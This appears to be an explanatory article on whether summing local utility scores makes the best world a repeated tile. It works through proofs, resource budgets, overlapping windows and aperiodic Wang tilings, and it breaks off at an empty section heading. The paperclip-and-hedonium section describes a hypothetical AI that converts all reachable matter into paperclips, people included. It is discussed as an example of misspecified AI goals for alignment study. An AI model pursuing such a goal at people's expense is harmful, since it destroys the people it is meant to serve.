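# Local and global utility functions in AI objectives: does adding up regional goodness force one repeated pattern?

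## What are local and global utility functions, and what is the tiling claim?

A utility function assigns every possible world a number, with higher numbers for better worlds. Economists and decision theorists use utility functions to describe preferences compactly, and researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) use them to describe the goals of machines. A utility function can take any form, but an especially common one divides the world into regions, scores each region by itself, and adds up the scores. A writer on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI, argues that this form has an odd consequence, since the best possible world then seems to be the single best region copied everywhere.

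### A garden scored bed by bed

In a garden with six beds, each bed can be a region. A region is a bounded piece of space and time, or any other unit that someone scores separately, such as a person or a single time step. A pattern is a complete way of filling one region, so strictly speaking, two tulip beds with the bulbs in different places hold different patterns. For simplicity, this example treats all tulip beds as having the same pattern.

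A local score is the number that a region gets on the basis of its own contents alone. Suppose the gardener gives 5 to a tulip bed and 3 to a lettuce bed, whatever grows in the rest of the garden. If the worth of the garden is simply the total of the six scores, the gardener has a local objective. In symbols, for a world w whose regions hold the patterns x₁, x₂, …, xₙ,

U(w) = s(x₁) + s(x₂) + … + s(xₙ),

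where s is the local score and U is the utility function.

A global objective is a utility function that cannot be written as such a sum, because the worth of one region depends on what the others contain. The gardener's neighbour has only two beds and wants both flowers and salad. She gives 10 to a garden with one tulip bed and one lettuce bed, 6 to a garden with two tulip beds and 4 to a garden with two lettuce beds. No set of bed scores adds up to these marks. Under a sum, the all-tulip and all-lettuce gardens must together be worth as much as the two mixed gardens together (tulips on the left and lettuce on the right, then the reverse), because each pair uses the same bed scores. The first gardener's rule meets this condition for two beds, since 10 + 6 equals 8 + 8, but the neighbour's marks do not, since 6 + 4 is less than 10 + 10.

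The test depends only on the scores, not on how anyone arrived at them. A judge who gives the whole garden a single score still has a local objective if her scores add up in the right way. A global objective also doesn't have to favour mixture. A judge who scores every garden by its worst bed fails the test (5 + 3 against 3 + 3), but she also ranks the all-tulip garden highest. "Global" covers every utility function that is not a sum of local scores, which is a very large and varied class.

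Decision theory often adds up separate scores. *Separability*, a textbook chapter, gives the example of a flat hunter who cares about size, location and price, so a list such as "40 square metres, central, £500" covers everything she ultimately cares about. The chapter treats weighing pros and cons as adding up subvalues, one for each attribute. A cheap, small flat in a good location scores high on price and location but low on size. There is no reason to expect repetition here, because the attributes are different kinds of thing and a good price can't be copied into the slot for location. The regions of a world are more alike. If any pattern can go into any region, the pattern that is best for one region is best for all of them and can be copied across the world.

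Related work uses some of these terms differently. The sense of "local" here is unrelated to a local optimum in a search, which is a solution that beats its near neighbours but perhaps not everything else. *Locality of goals* measures how local a goal is by the smallest ball around a system that contains the information needed to tell whether its goal is met. A basic thermostat's goal is very local because it depends only on the thermostat's own input. The total happiness of everyone in every galaxy is about as non-local as a goal can be on that measure, but it is a local objective in the sense used here. *On Goal-Models* calls utility functions in general "global" because they take any state or history of the world as input. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski works on a different kind of "tiling" theorem, about whether agents would trust successors that reason as they do.

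### The claim in two parts

The LessWrong user tailcalled made the argument about repetition in a note of a few sentences, no later than December 2024. tailcalled first observes that people often think of the utility function as "basically-local", scoring the goodness of each region and adding up the scores. tailcalled then makes two claims.

The first is that summing regional goodness "basically-guarantees" an optimal pattern for a single region, and that the best world is therefore a tiling of that pattern. Tiling means filling the world with copies of one pattern; when the copies repeat at a fixed spacing, the tiling is periodic. In the garden, the result is six beds of tulips and a total of 30. Each bed switched to lettuce would lower the total by 2 points, because no other bed's score would rise.

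How dull such a world would be depends on the size of the regions, which the note doesn't specify. Regions the size of a flower bed would give a world of identical flower beds. But a region could also be as large as a city, with all of a city's variety, and then people would notice the repetition only if they travelled to another city.

Tailcalled's second claim is that a preference for variation probably just makes some distribution of patterns optimal, and that the best world is then "a tiling of samples from said distribution". A distribution here is a list of patterns with the share of regions that each one gets. A gardener who likes variety might do best with half the beds in tulips, a third in lettuce and a sixth in herbs. Enlarging the garden from six beds to six million would not change these shares or add a new kind of bed. This is a looser sense of "tiling", because samples from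 a distribution need not repeat at a fixed spacing, and neighbouring beds may differ.

The note states the first claim more strongly than the second. The first is close to a mathematical statement, which one can prove or refute once the assumptions are stated. The second needs the qualifier "likely" because it concerns a kind of global objective. If the gardener prefers variety, the value of a tulip bed depends on how many other tulip beds there are. The second claim amounts to a warning that giving up the plain sum does not by itself eliminate repetition. Whether the warning holds depends on exactly how the preference for variety works.

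Tailcalled called the habit of thinking in local terms "one of the biggest alignment obstacles". Alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people want. The note contains no argument for this ranking and no comparison with other obstacles. The worry seems to be that someone could work out exactly what makes a region good, have a very capable AI maximise the sum of that score across regions, and still get a future that hardly anyone would choose.

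### Windows over time steps and people

A discussion under the LessWrong post *I'm no longer sure that I buy dutch book arguments* gives some reason to think the habit is as common as the note supposes. (A Dutch book is a set of bets that guarantees a loss to whoever accepts all of them. Dutch book arguments hold that an agent with inconsistent preferences is open to such a loss, and they are a common reason for thinking that a rational agent must have a utility function.) The participants disagreed about what a utility function should take as its input. One of them argued that if the input is the state of the world at a moment, the function handles sequential decisions badly. If the input is a whole trajectory, the history of the world from beginning to end, that problem goes away, but every behaviour then maximises some utility function, such as one that gives 1 to the history the behaviour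 produces and 0 to all others. Saying that an agent maximises a utility function therefore rules out no behaviour.

Another commenter suggested defining utility as a weighted sum of local value, as if a small window slid over the world and each view through it got a score. In reinforcement learning, which trains AI systems by numerical feedback, the window is one time step wide and slides along the history, and a reward function scores how good each step looks. In utilitarianism, the window is the size of a person and slides over all of space and time. A view with nobody in it gets zero or some other default, and a view with a person in it gets a number for how happy that person is, how well they are thriving, or how far their preferences are satisfied. Both objectives are local, with time steps as the regions in the first and persons in the second. The commenter also allowed for wider windows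 that take in several steps at once. These can overlap, which complicates the argument about tiling.

The commenter grouped average utilitarianism with total utilitarianism, which is only partly right. Total utilitarianism adds up everyone's happiness, so it fits the window picture exactly. Average utilitarianism fits as long as the number of people is fixed, because dividing by a fixed number is the same as applying a constant weight. Once the population can vary, it is no longer local. For example, adding a person with happiness 4 to a world with one inhabitant lowers the average from 10 to 7 if that inhabitant has happiness 10, but raises it from 2 to 3 if the inhabitant has happiness 2. A sum of local scores would have to credit the newcomer with the same amount in both cases.

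The same commenter had reservations about the word "reward", because people usually take it to mean a signal that the agent can observe, and an agent cannot observe everyone's happiness. The other participant replied that one can drop that requirement and let the reward at each time step be the net happiness at that step, which makes utilitarianism a reward function as well. This works when happiness adds up over time. For example, if one person has happiness 4 and then 6, and another has 5 and then 5, the total is 20 whether one adds by person (10 + 10) or by time step (9 + 11).

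Adding up value over persons and adding it up over time steps can give different results when a life is worth more or less than its moments taken singly. Many people think that a life that improves is better than one with the same moments in reverse order. That difference is visible only in a window that covers more than one time step, such as a person's whole life. A utility function that reflects this view is therefore local if the regions are persons and global if they are time steps. Calling an objective local always presupposes a way of dividing up the world, and the supposed optimum changes with the division. It is the best life repeated over and over if the regions are persons, and the best moment repeated if they are time steps. Even the division into time steps is open to dispute. The commenter who proposed the windows pointed out that relativity leaves no room for a simple "state"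 of the whole world at a time, and the other commenter replied that the goals of agents need not follow fundamental physics. Regions bounded in both space and time avoid this problem.

The reward hypothesis, which the computer scientist Richard Sutton put forward, holds that everything people mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising the expected total of a numerical reward received over time. If that were true, and if the reward at each step depended on that step alone, then every goal would be a local objective with time steps as its regions. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues tried to specify completely the requirements that goals must meet for the hypothesis to hold, rather than affirm or reject it. Writing a goal as a sum is therefore a substantive assumption, one that some goals may not satisfy.

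Convenience probably explains much of the sum's appeal. According to *On Goal-Models*, the central examples of utility functions depend on fairly simple features that one can evaluate in basically all possible worlds. A local objective fits that description well, since one can apply the same scoring rule to every region of a universe of any size. In the discussion of Dutch books, the commenter with the windows thought that highly capable agents would tend to behave as though they had simple utility functions, but was not sure there was an argument for this.

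To reason about utility functions that are not local, we would first have to narrow them down to a class with some usable structure other than the sum. A remark in the thread with tailcalled's claim makes this point and raises the question of what structure would be general but still nontrivial. If every function is allowed, including the invented one that gives 1 to a single history and 0 to the rest, there is no common structure to reason about.

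### Paperclips and hedonium

The image of tiling is older than tailcalled's note. People who write about the dangers of AI have long talked of a machine that would "tile the universe with paperclips", a hypothetical AI whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible and which turns all the matter it can reach into them, people included. Another version is "tiling the universe with hedonium", imaginary matter arranged to yield the most pleasure per unit. A commenter on *I'm no longer sure that I buy dutch book arguments* describes an AI that would fill the universe with tiny humans saying "good job".

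All of these goals are local objectives. You can find the number of paperclips in the world by counting them in each region and adding the counts, and the same goes for units of pleasure and for tiny humans with a kind word. Almost everybody agrees that a universe of paperclips would be worthless, and the obvious explanation is that the machine had the wrong score. People disagree more about hedonium. A hedonistic utilitarian, who holds that pleasure is the only thing good in itself, may have no objection to it, while most others feel that something has gone badly wrong.

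Tailcalled's claim extends the worry to local scores that nobody would call wrong. Suppose the local score includes friendship, discovery, music and everything else that makes a stretch of life worth having, all in the right proportions. If the claim is correct, a world that repeats one such stretch endlessly still gets the highest total, and a better local score would only improve the stretch that repeats.

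## When regions do not affect each other, does the sum force one pattern?

The sum forces one pattern if three conditions hold. Whoever fills the world must be free to put any pattern into any region, the contents of one region must not alter other regions or use up anything they need, and the same local score must apply everywhere. Under these conditions, tailcalled's first claim can be proved in a few lines. The harder questions are about what happens when one of the conditions fails.

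### The proof

Suppose one pattern scores at least as high as every other, and call its score M. Region i holds some pattern xᵢ, and s(xᵢ) is at most M because M is the highest score there is. The same goes for each of the n regions, so adding up gives

s(x₁) + s(x₂) + … + s(xₙ) ≤ n × M.

No world can be worth more than n × M. A world with the best pattern in every region is worth exactly that, so it is a best world. If only one pattern scores M, it is the only best world, because any other world has at least one region that scores below M, and no region can score above M to make up for it.

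There may be no best pattern, for instance because scores can get ever closer to 10 without reaching it. Even then, if a world has finitely many regions, copying its highest-scoring region over all the others lowers no region's score. Every such world, however varied, therefore has a repetitive counterpart with a total at least as high. This argument fails with infinitely many regions, since many quite different worlds may all have an infinite total.

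The proof also shows that a sum makes the best planting easier to find. A garden of six beds and three possible crops allows 729 plantings, but a gardener with a local objective can find the best one by comparing three numbers. She still needs only three numbers for 100 beds, which allow about 5 × 10⁴⁷ plantings.

### Counting copies

If one rule applies everywhere, it makes no difference which regions hold which pattern. Only the pattern counts matter, that is, how many regions hold each pattern. Writing N(p) for the number of regions that hold pattern p, the objective becomes

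U = N(p₁) × s(p₁) + N(p₂) × s(p₂) + …,

where the counts add up to n. A garden with four tulip beds and two lettuce beds is worth 4 × 5 + 2 × 3 = 26, wherever the lettuce is.

This expression is linear in the counts, so the millionth copy of a pattern adds as much as the first. Dividing by n gives the average score per region, which is a weighted average of the patterns' scores and so can't exceed the highest of them. Half tulips and half lettuce averages 4 per bed, midway between all lettuce at 3 and all tulips at 5, and every other mixture lies on the same straight line. A mixture could score higher than all tulips only if the line bulged upwards between its ends.

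Everyday choices rarely look like this. People buy both bread and milk because a second loaf is worth less than the first to someone who has no milk. But bread and milk are means to a breakfast, which can be part of what makes a single region good. For a local objective, the question is whether a second good region adds as much as the first. *No Easy Eutopia* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025), an essay on how hard it would be to reach a nearly ideal future, discusses moral views on which it does. The essay grants in a footnote that most goods have diminishing returns at familiar scales, but only in their usefulness for some further end, whereas its claim is about value itself. The proof does not cover objectives in which later copies count for less, such as those with a variety preference, because they are not linear in the counts.

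### Ties, shade and special places

If tulips and roses tie for the highest score at 5 each, then a garden of tulips, a garden of roses and every mixture of the two are each worth 30, so the sum no longer forces one pattern. The agricultural economist Quirino Paris finds ties of this kind appealing in farm models because they allow every activity in the model to run at once, whatever the number of constraints. But a tie gives no reason to prefer variety, and a planner who finds it easier to copy one design than to make several will probably copy.

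*No Easy Eutopia* considers it unlikely that several arrangements would tie by offering exactly the same value for the resources they use. That seems right if the score depends on every detail of a region, but less convincing if many details don't affect it. A count of paperclips is the same whichever way the paperclips point, and a score that measures only pleasure is the same for two equally pleasant evenings, one with Mozart and one with jazz. Differences in resource use would break many of these ties, since one evening might need more musicians, but perhaps not all of them.

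The proof also rules out mixtures that score almost as well as the best pattern, without showing how small the difference is. If roses score 4.99, replacing three of the six tulip beds with roses lowers the total by only 0.03, or a tenth of one per cent.

Differences in physical conditions have a more visible effect. Suppose two of the six beds lie in deep shade, where tulips won't grow. The best garden then has four beds of tulips and two of lettuce. The proof applies to the sunny beds and the shaded beds separately, so each kind of region has its own best pattern, which is repeated in every region of that kind. The amount of variety depends on how many kinds of region there are. At large scales the universe is approximately homogeneous, as *No Easy Eutopia* notes, so very large regions would mostly offer the same opportunities. Small regions differ more. If no two had quite the same conditions,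 each could have its own best pattern, with no exact copies, but the patterns might differ only in small details, such as how deep the bulbs are planted.

Letting the scoring rule vary with place is a bigger change, though some variation doesn't affect which pattern is best. If next year's beds count for half as much as this year's, every score for next year shrinks by the same factor and tulips still score highest. But suppose tulips score 5 and lettuce 3 in odd-numbered beds, and the reverse in even-numbered beds. The best garden then alternates tulips and lettuce and is worth 30. One can make any world the unique best by giving each region 1 point for the contents it has in that world and 0 for anything else. The total is still a sum of separate scores, and its maximum is still the sum of the regional maxima, but different regions can now reach their maxima with different patterns.

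So addition forces repetition only when the same rule applies to every region. A single rule is hard to give up, because without it two regions with identical contents could differ in worth merely because of where they are. A single rule can still respect the different wants of people in Lima and people in Vienna, because people's wants are part of what their region contains. But if the planner can also decide who lives where, the proof applies again, and the best combination of inhabitants and surroundings fills every region.

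### A shared budget

In the cases so far, a choice in one region did not affect the options in the others. With a shared budget it can, even though the objective is still a plain sum. Suppose there are 100 regions, 320 units of a resource such as energy, and three patterns to choose from. A region can also stay empty, which uses none of the resource and scores zero.

| Pattern | Score | Cost in units | Score per unit |
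|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 5 | 2 |
| B | 6 | 2 | 3 |
| C | 3 | 1 | 3 |

Pattern A has the highest score, but 100 copies would need 500 units. The budget covers 64 copies, which leaves 36 regions empty and gives a total of 640. Putting B everywhere gives 600 and leaves 120 units unused. Upgrading a region from B to A takes 3 more units and adds 4 points, so the unused units allow 40 upgrades. The result is 40 regions of A and 60 of B, for a total of 400 + 360 = 760.

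Pattern C has no place in the best plan, even though it scores as much per unit as B and more than A, because each C takes up a whole region. One A and three Cs fill four regions, use 8 units and score 19, while four Bs fill the same regions with the same number of units and score 24. A plan with 45 A, 40 B and 15 C uses the whole budget and scores 735. Replacing one A and three Cs with four Bs five times turns it into the plan with 40 A and 60 B and adds 25 points.

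To check that no plan scores more than 760, we can assign a value of 10/3 points to each region and 4/3 points to each unit of the resource. What pattern A uses is then worth 10/3 + 20/3 = 10 points, which equals its score. What B uses is worth 10/3 + 8/3 = 6, also equal to its score. What C uses is worth about 4.67, but C scores only 3. Since no pattern scores more than the value of what it uses, no plan can score more than the value of all 100 regions and all 320 units, which is 760. Any plan that includes C scores less than 760.

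Mathematicians call such prices Lagrange multipliers. According to *Generalized Lagrange Multiplier Method for Solving Problems of Optimum Allocation of Resources*, the method may fail to solve some problems, but any solution it finds is correct. *A Generalized Lagrange-Multiplier Method for Constrained Matrix Games* applies these prices to contests in which two opposing sides divide limited resources among independent cells, such as battlefields, supply routes or marketing ventures, and the overall payoff is the sum of the cells' payoffs.

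Some best plan uses at most two patterns, whatever the numbers and however many patterns are on offer. A plan that uses three or more has at least three counts to adjust but only two totals to keep fixed, the number of regions and the amount of resource. Some exchange therefore leaves both totals unchanged, like the exchange of one A and three Cs for four Bs. If the exchange affects the score, the planner can raise the score by making it in one direction or the other. If it doesn't, she loses nothing by making it. She can continue until one of the patterns runs out, then repeat the process with the remaining patterns until at most two are left.

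This is a standard result in linear programming, the mathematics of maximising a linear total within linear limits. Panik's *Linear Programming and Resource Allocation Modeling* lists the assumptions behind such models of a firm, including that its activities do not interact, returns to scale are constant and quantities are divisible. *The Support of Integer Optimal Solutions* (Aliev, De Loera and colleagues, 2017) explains that a linear problem with m constraints has an optimal solution in which at most m of the quantities are nonzero. Without a budget, the number of regions is the only constraint, so one pattern is enough, as in the original theorem. A budget adds a second constraint, so up to two patterns may be needed.

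A further constraint can add another pattern to the best plan. Suppose each copy of B also needs one unit of a rare metal, and there are only 40 units of it. The best plan is then 45 A, 40 B and 15 C, worth 735, which is 25 points less than before. The plan includes C only because the metal is scarce. With another 20 units, the planner would go back to two patterns, and if there had been 80 units from the start, the new constraint would have changed nothing.

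Whole numbers complicate matters slightly. With a budget of 322 units, the ideal plan calls for 40⅔ regions of A and 59⅓ of B. The best plan in whole regions has 41 A, 58 B and a single C, worth 761, with C there only to use up what is left over. For whole-number problems Aliev and colleagues prove that some optimal solution uses no more than

2m × log₂(2√m × K)

different patterns, where m is again the number of constraints and K is the largest cost in the problem (all costs being whole numbers). With two constraints and costs of up to 5 units, that makes 15 patterns. With costs of up to a million units it makes 85. The formula contains neither the number of regions nor the number of patterns on offer, so enlarging the world a billionfold would not raise the limit.

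Agricultural economists encountered this result when modelling real farms. In *Positive Mathematical Programming*, Howitt (1991) gives a simple example in which farmers with five acres grow three of wheat and two of oats, although wheat earns more per acre. If land is the only constraint, the best plan in a linear model is five acres of wheat. Howitt attributes such overspecialisation to models having fewer binding constraints than farmers have crops. Earlier modellers had added constraints, such as crop rotation rules, to bring back the missing crops. Howitt instead made the cost of an acre of wheat rise as wheat spreads, for instance onto less suitable soil. *Positive Mathematical Programming Approaches* (Heckelei, Britz and Zhang, 2012), a review of later work, describes the realistic mix of crops in such models as a key reason for the models' success.

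Howitt's farmers maximise profit and need not care about variety. They grow a mix of crops because costs are not proportional to acreage. A local objective could also produce variety if the thousandth copy of a pattern were harder to make than the first. *No Easy Eutopia* acknowledges a similar practical complication, that a larger civilisation might get more out of each unit of resource through specialisation and trade, and assumes that such effects level off at large enough scales. That seems reasonable for galaxies too far apart to trade, but much less so for neighbouring towns, where one may do well because the other makes something different.

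### How large is a tile?

The proof works for regions of any size. According to Moorhouse and MacAskill, if value is separable at some level of detail, a single arrangement of resources must be the most value-efficient, and the best possible future contains as many copies of it as possible. They leave open whether this arrangement would be a planet with a history spanning whole epochs or a brief, simple experience of bliss on a computer the size of a sugar cube.

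A local objective can therefore still be complex. A region as large as a civilisation could hold thousands of years of history, with many languages and conflicts. Within it, the value of one city could depend in any way on all the others. A local objective requires only that the value of the whole civilisation not depend on what other civilisations are like.

Drawing large regions does not by itself make the tile large. If the value of a large region is itself a sum over smaller parts, and the conditions of the theorem hold for those parts too, then the best large pattern is just many copies of the best small one. For example, if only the pleasure of separate moments counts, a tile the size of a city consists of copies of the best moment. A large tile stays varied only if the objective gives value to relations among its parts, such as a friendship that lasts for decades or a city's place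 in the history of a country. (Regions that overlap need separate treatment.) If the whole universe is a single region, every utility function counts as local and the theorem is trivial. But even a tile the size of a galaxy might occur billions of times, since Moorhouse and MacAskill estimate that humanity could affect 20 billion galaxies.

The best pattern also depends on what is scarce. In the budget example, space and the resource were both limited. With unlimited space and 320 units of resource, A would no longer be used despite having the highest score, because 64 copies of A are worth 640 while 160 copies of B, or 320 of C, are worth 960. The best patterns are then those with the highest score per unit of resource. Hedonium is the best-known tile of this type. The encyclopedia entry *Hedonium* traces the term to a 2012 essay by Carl Shulman. Scarce resources tend to favour small tiles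 if much of a larger pattern adds little to its score, but they favour large ones if the parts are worth much more together than apart.

Whether anyone could find the best tile is a separate question, which came up in an exchange about economic growth. *More on “multiple world-size economies per atom”* repeats Karnofsky's argument from his earlier post *This Can't Go On* that another 8,200 years of growth at today's rate would require several economies the size of today's world economy for every atom. Readers of that earlier post wondered whether humanity could find the best arrangement of all the atoms within the lifetime of the universe. One suggested that this might be unnecessary, because there could be a maximally valuable tile, much smaller than all the available matter, that people could duplicate indefinitely.

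The reply was that nobody would know whether a small arrangement is the best, because they would have to prove that no larger arrangement does better, and the number of possible arrangements grows exponentially with size. People also lack an exact mathematical definition of human values, and may never have one or even want one.

If the objective is known to be a sum over small regions, there is no need to worry that a larger arrangement might be better, because the proof shows that none can beat copies of the best small pattern. But the worry still has force for human values, because nobody knows at what scale they add up, if they do at any scale. Testing small arrangements can't settle this, since some value might appear only in larger ones. And if the right regions are as large as a civilisation, searching for the best pattern within even one region is hopeless.

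The same commenter pointed out that repetition doesn't require a proof. If someone builds an arrangement that is clearly more valuable than any other known arrangement, the neighbours may voluntarily copy it until it fills the galaxy. Progress might then stop, even if it is far from the best possible arrangement. The commenter was much less worried by this than by futures in which everyone dies.

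How much such a civilisation would lose depends on how much better the best pattern is than the others. A world filled with copies of a tile that has a tenth of the best score reaches only a tenth of its potential. Moorhouse and MacAskill think the very best uses of resources are probably far better than almost all others. Part of their evidence is a survey in which over half the respondents rated their most intense experience as at least twice as intense as their second most intense. This is weak evidence because it concerns remembered intensity, not value per unit of resource.

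## What changes when the scored regions overlap?

Everything proved so far assumes that regions share no contents. If two regions overlap, filling one partly fills the other, and the best pattern for one may rule out the best pattern for its neighbour. Overlap is common. It occurs when someone judges a life by every ten-year stretch in it, rather than by separate decades, or judges each house in a street together with the houses on either side. As before, a window is whatever gets a single score. Here it covers a group of neighbouring cells, which are the smallest units that someone can fill.

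### The best pair cannot follow itself

Suppose each cell in an endless row holds A or B, and we score every window of two neighbouring cells, reading from left to right. AA gets 1, AB gets 3, BA gets 2 and BB gets 0. AB scores highest, but it can't fill every window, because the window after an AB starts with that B and must be BA or BB. The row ABABAB… always follows AB with BA, the better of the two, so its windows score 3, 2, 3, 2 and so on, which averages 2.5.

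No row has a higher average. A row must contain a BA between one AB and the next, because it has to return from B to A. So in the long run, at most half the windows can hold AB, and the others score at most 2 each.

The best row may not even contain the highest-scoring window. Suppose AA scores 2 instead of 1, and BA scores 0 instead of 2. AB still has the highest score, but a BA must come between any two ABs, so ABABAB… averages only 1.5. The best row is AAAA…, which averages 2.

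This objective is local if the regions are windows, but not if they are cells, because the value of an A depends on its neighbours. Using windows instead violates the condition that the planner can put any pattern into any region.

### The best loop

Even when the scored windows overlap, some periodic row of cells always reaches the highest possible average score, provided there are finitely many kinds of cell and the windows have a fixed length. *Phase Transition of Laminated Models at Any Temperature* (2010) states this as a theorem about physical models, in which kinds of particle correspond to kinds of cell and low energy corresponds to a high score. Physicists call an arrangement with the lowest energy a ground state. A few mistakes in an endless row leave its average unchanged, so Miękisz's survey of non-periodic ground states, *Quasicrystal problem* (2024), also requires that no change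 to finitely many cells of a ground state would lower the energy.

The proof represents the row as a route on a map. If the windows are three cells long and the letters are A and B, the map has four points, one for each of the two-letter words AA, AB, BA and BB. Each window is an arrow from its first two letters to its last two, labelled with the window's score. The window ABB, for example, is an arrow from AB to BB. Every row of cells corresponds to a route along the arrows, and vice versa.

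Since there are only four points, any route returns to a point it has already visited within four steps, and the steps between the two visits form a closed loop. Removing that loop and joining the ends leaves a possible route, so we can keep removing loops until at most three steps remain. A long route therefore consists almost entirely of loops, and its long-run average can't exceed the average of the best loop. Repeating the best loop forever gives a periodic row with exactly that average.

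A loop that visits no point twice has at most as many steps as there are points. With k letters and windows of m cells there are k^(m−1) points, so some best row has a period of at most

k^(m−1).

In the pair example, the points are A and B. The loop from A to itself averages 1, the loop from B to itself averages 0, and the loop from A to B and back averages 2.5. This last loop has period 2, the longest that the formula allows. *Possible disordered ground states for close-packed polytypes and their diffraction patterns* credits Charles Radin and Lawrence Schulman with the theorem and this limit. They also showed that if there are no ties, the best row has to be periodic. Ties allow disorder, because if two periodic patterns are equally good and switching between them doesn't lower the score, any jumble of stretches of the two is just as good.

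Longer windows can require longer periods. If the windows AAB, ABB, BBA and BAA each score 1 point and the other four score nothing, the only row with a point in every window is AABBAABB…, which has period 4, again the most the formula allows. With 26 letters and windows of six, the limit on the period is 26⁵, nearly 12 million letters, or about twenty novels. Most scores would have much shorter best loops, but a period can be long enough that nobody inside the row would notice the repetition.

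### One defector in four

On a grid, each cell has neighbours on all sides, so the map of words no longer works so simply. *Optimizing Wealth by a Game within Cellular Automata* (Hoffmann, Seredyński and Désérable, 2025) reports a computer experiment that illustrates what a sum of overlapping local payoffs can produce. A cellular automaton is a grid of cells that change state according to the states of their neighbours. In the experiment, every cell either cooperates or defects, and plays a version of the prisoner's dilemma with its eight neighbours and with itself. A cooperator gets 1 from each cooperator, a defector gets 3 from each cooperator, and nobody gets anything from a defector. The objective is the total of all payoffs.

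In the standard game, a defector gains less than twice what a cooperator does, and universal cooperation gives the highest total. Hoffmann and colleagues chose the payoff of 3 to make a mixture better. The highest payoff a cell can get is 24, for a defector surrounded by eight cooperators. Not every cell can get this, because each such defector needs eight cooperating neighbours.

The researchers searched for good patterns with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines and mutates candidate patterns and keeps the improvements. On a 6 by 6 grid, it found patterns with nine isolated defectors and 27 cooperators. These patterns score 387 in total, or 10.75 per cell, compared with 9 per cell if everyone cooperates. Each defector gets 24, but each cooperator gets only 5, 6 or 7, so three quarters of the cells do worse than under universal cooperation. However, the researchers assume that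 everyone then shares the proceeds equally.

A short argument proves that nothing better exists, which a search of this kind can't do. The total is a sum over neighbouring pairs, where two cooperators earn 2 together, a cooperator and a defector earn 3, and two defectors earn nothing, plus 1 for each cooperator from playing itself. We can divide each of these amounts equally among the two-by-two windows that contain the pair or cell. A window with one defector then gets 10.75, a window with two defectors side by side gets 10.5, a window of cooperators gets 9, and all other windows get less. If opposite edges of the grid join up, there are as many windows as cells, so the average per cell can't exceed 10.75, and it reaches that limit only if every window contains exactly one defector.

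More than one pattern meets this condition. If defectors occupy every second cell of every second row, any of those rows can be shifted sideways by one cell without changing the total. Hoffmann and colleagues found several of these shifted patterns. A large grid has an enormous number of them, many with no short period, but they all have one defector in every four cells and look much alike.

If the sides of the grid have an odd number of cells, the condition can't hold, because the total number of cells isn't divisible by four. The best patterns the search found on such grids combine isolated defectors with adjacent pairs, and each contains a single two-by-two block of cooperators. These irregularities affect the average less as the grid grows, and it rises from 10.6 on a 5-by-5 grid to about 10.71 on a 15-by-15 grid. Hoffmann and colleagues also cut the best patterns into small templates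 and built a rule that adjusts one cell at a time to fit a template. The rule produced optimal and near-optimal patterns without using information about the whole grid.

### Tiles that never repeat

A much larger survey of simple rules also found only repetition. In *A New Kind of Science*, Wolfram considered grids of black and white cells in which the surroundings of every cell must match one of a fixed set of templates. There are 4,294,967,296 such sets. About 767 million cannot be satisfied, and each of the other 3.5 billion can be satisfied by one of just 171 simple repetitive patterns.

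In 1961 the logician Hao Wang made a similar conjecture about square tiles with coloured edges, now called Wang tiles. Neighbouring tiles must have the same colour on their shared edge, tiles can't be rotated, and each can be used any number of times. Wang thought that any set of tiles that can cover the plane can also cover it periodically. His student Robert Berger disproved this in 1966 with a set that can cover the plane, but never periodically. According to *Planar aperiodic tile sets* (2023), Berger's first set had 20,426 tiles. Raphael Robinson reduced the number to 56 in 1971, or to six if the tiles can be rotated and reflected.

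Jeandel and Rao (2015), in *An aperiodic set of 11 Wang tiles*, used an exhaustive computer search to prove that the smallest aperiodic set of Wang tiles has 11 tiles and four colours. Every set of ten or fewer tiles either cannot cover the plane or can cover it periodically. *Metallic mean Wang tiles II* (2024) gives the computing time for the sets of 11 as one year on 100 processors.

Such a set becomes an objective if we give one point for every pair of neighbouring tiles whose shared edge matches. Each score depends on two neighbouring cells, as in the row of As and Bs. A perfect world gets a point at every edge, and no perfect world is periodic. Filling the plane with copies of one rectangular block leaves at least one mismatched edge per block, so the average score is below the maximum. Miękisz describes the same construction in terms of energy, with 56 types of particle for Robinson's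 56 tiles and one unit of energy for each mismatch.

The loop argument breaks down on a plane because the border around a block gets longer as the block grows, so the number of ways to colour the border grows too. In a row, only a few cells connect the left part to the right part. Those cells can hold only a limited number of words, so a word eventually repeats and the loop closes. On a plane, there may be no block of any size whose left edge matches its right edge and whose top matches its bottom. On a strip of fixed height, the old proof works again if each column is treated as one letter, but the limit on the period rises steeply with the height. For 11 tiles and a strip ten cells high, the limit is 11¹⁰, or about 26 billion columns.

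This refutes the general claim that a sum of local scores always has a periodic optimum. However, a periodic pattern can score as close to the optimum as one likes. If copies of a 1,000 by 1,000 square of tiles with no mismatched edges cover the plane, only the edges along the seams can fail, and those are 2,000 of the 2 million edges that belong to each copy. The periodic world therefore gets at least 99.9 per cent of the perfect score, and a larger square would raise that figure. A planner who finds copying even slightly easier than following a non-periodic design would go back to copying.

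### Patches that keep coming back

The perfect worlds are also more repetitive than the word "non-periodic" suggests. Miękisz explains that in the standard examples, all the perfect tilings look the same locally, and any finite patch appears with the same frequency in each. (He leaves aside tilings with a fault line, where two perfect halves meet.) A patch as big as a city has infinitely many exact copies, but not at a fixed spacing. This comes close to tailcalled's looser sense of tiling, in which the best world is a set of patterns in fixed proportions.

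Labbé (2018), in *Substitutive structure of Jeandel-Rao aperiodic tilings*, found that the tilings in a large family using the 11 tiles are made up entirely of 19 different patches of 45 to 112 tiles. *Stable quasicrystalline ground states* describes a few non-periodic arrangements that are nearly periodic in a stronger sense. If one ignores a certain fraction of their cells, the rest of the pattern is periodic, with a longer period when that fraction is smaller.

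A one-dimensional example shows how little variety is needed to avoid a period. Starting with 0 and repeatedly replacing each 0 with 01 and each 1 with 0 produces a sequence that begins 0100101001001 and never becomes periodic. It contains only n + 1 different strings of length n, so just 11 of the 1,024 possible strings of ten zeros and ones ever occur. This count keeps growing with n, which can't happen in a periodic row. But someone whose experiences each spanned ten cells could have only 11 kinds of experience.

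The "hat", a shape discovered in 2023, shows the difference between the two ideas even more clearly. Copies of it, turned in various directions and sometimes flipped over, can cover the plane, but never periodically. If the complaint about a tiled world is that everything in it is a copy, the same complaint applies to a world of hats.

### How typical is a periodic optimum?

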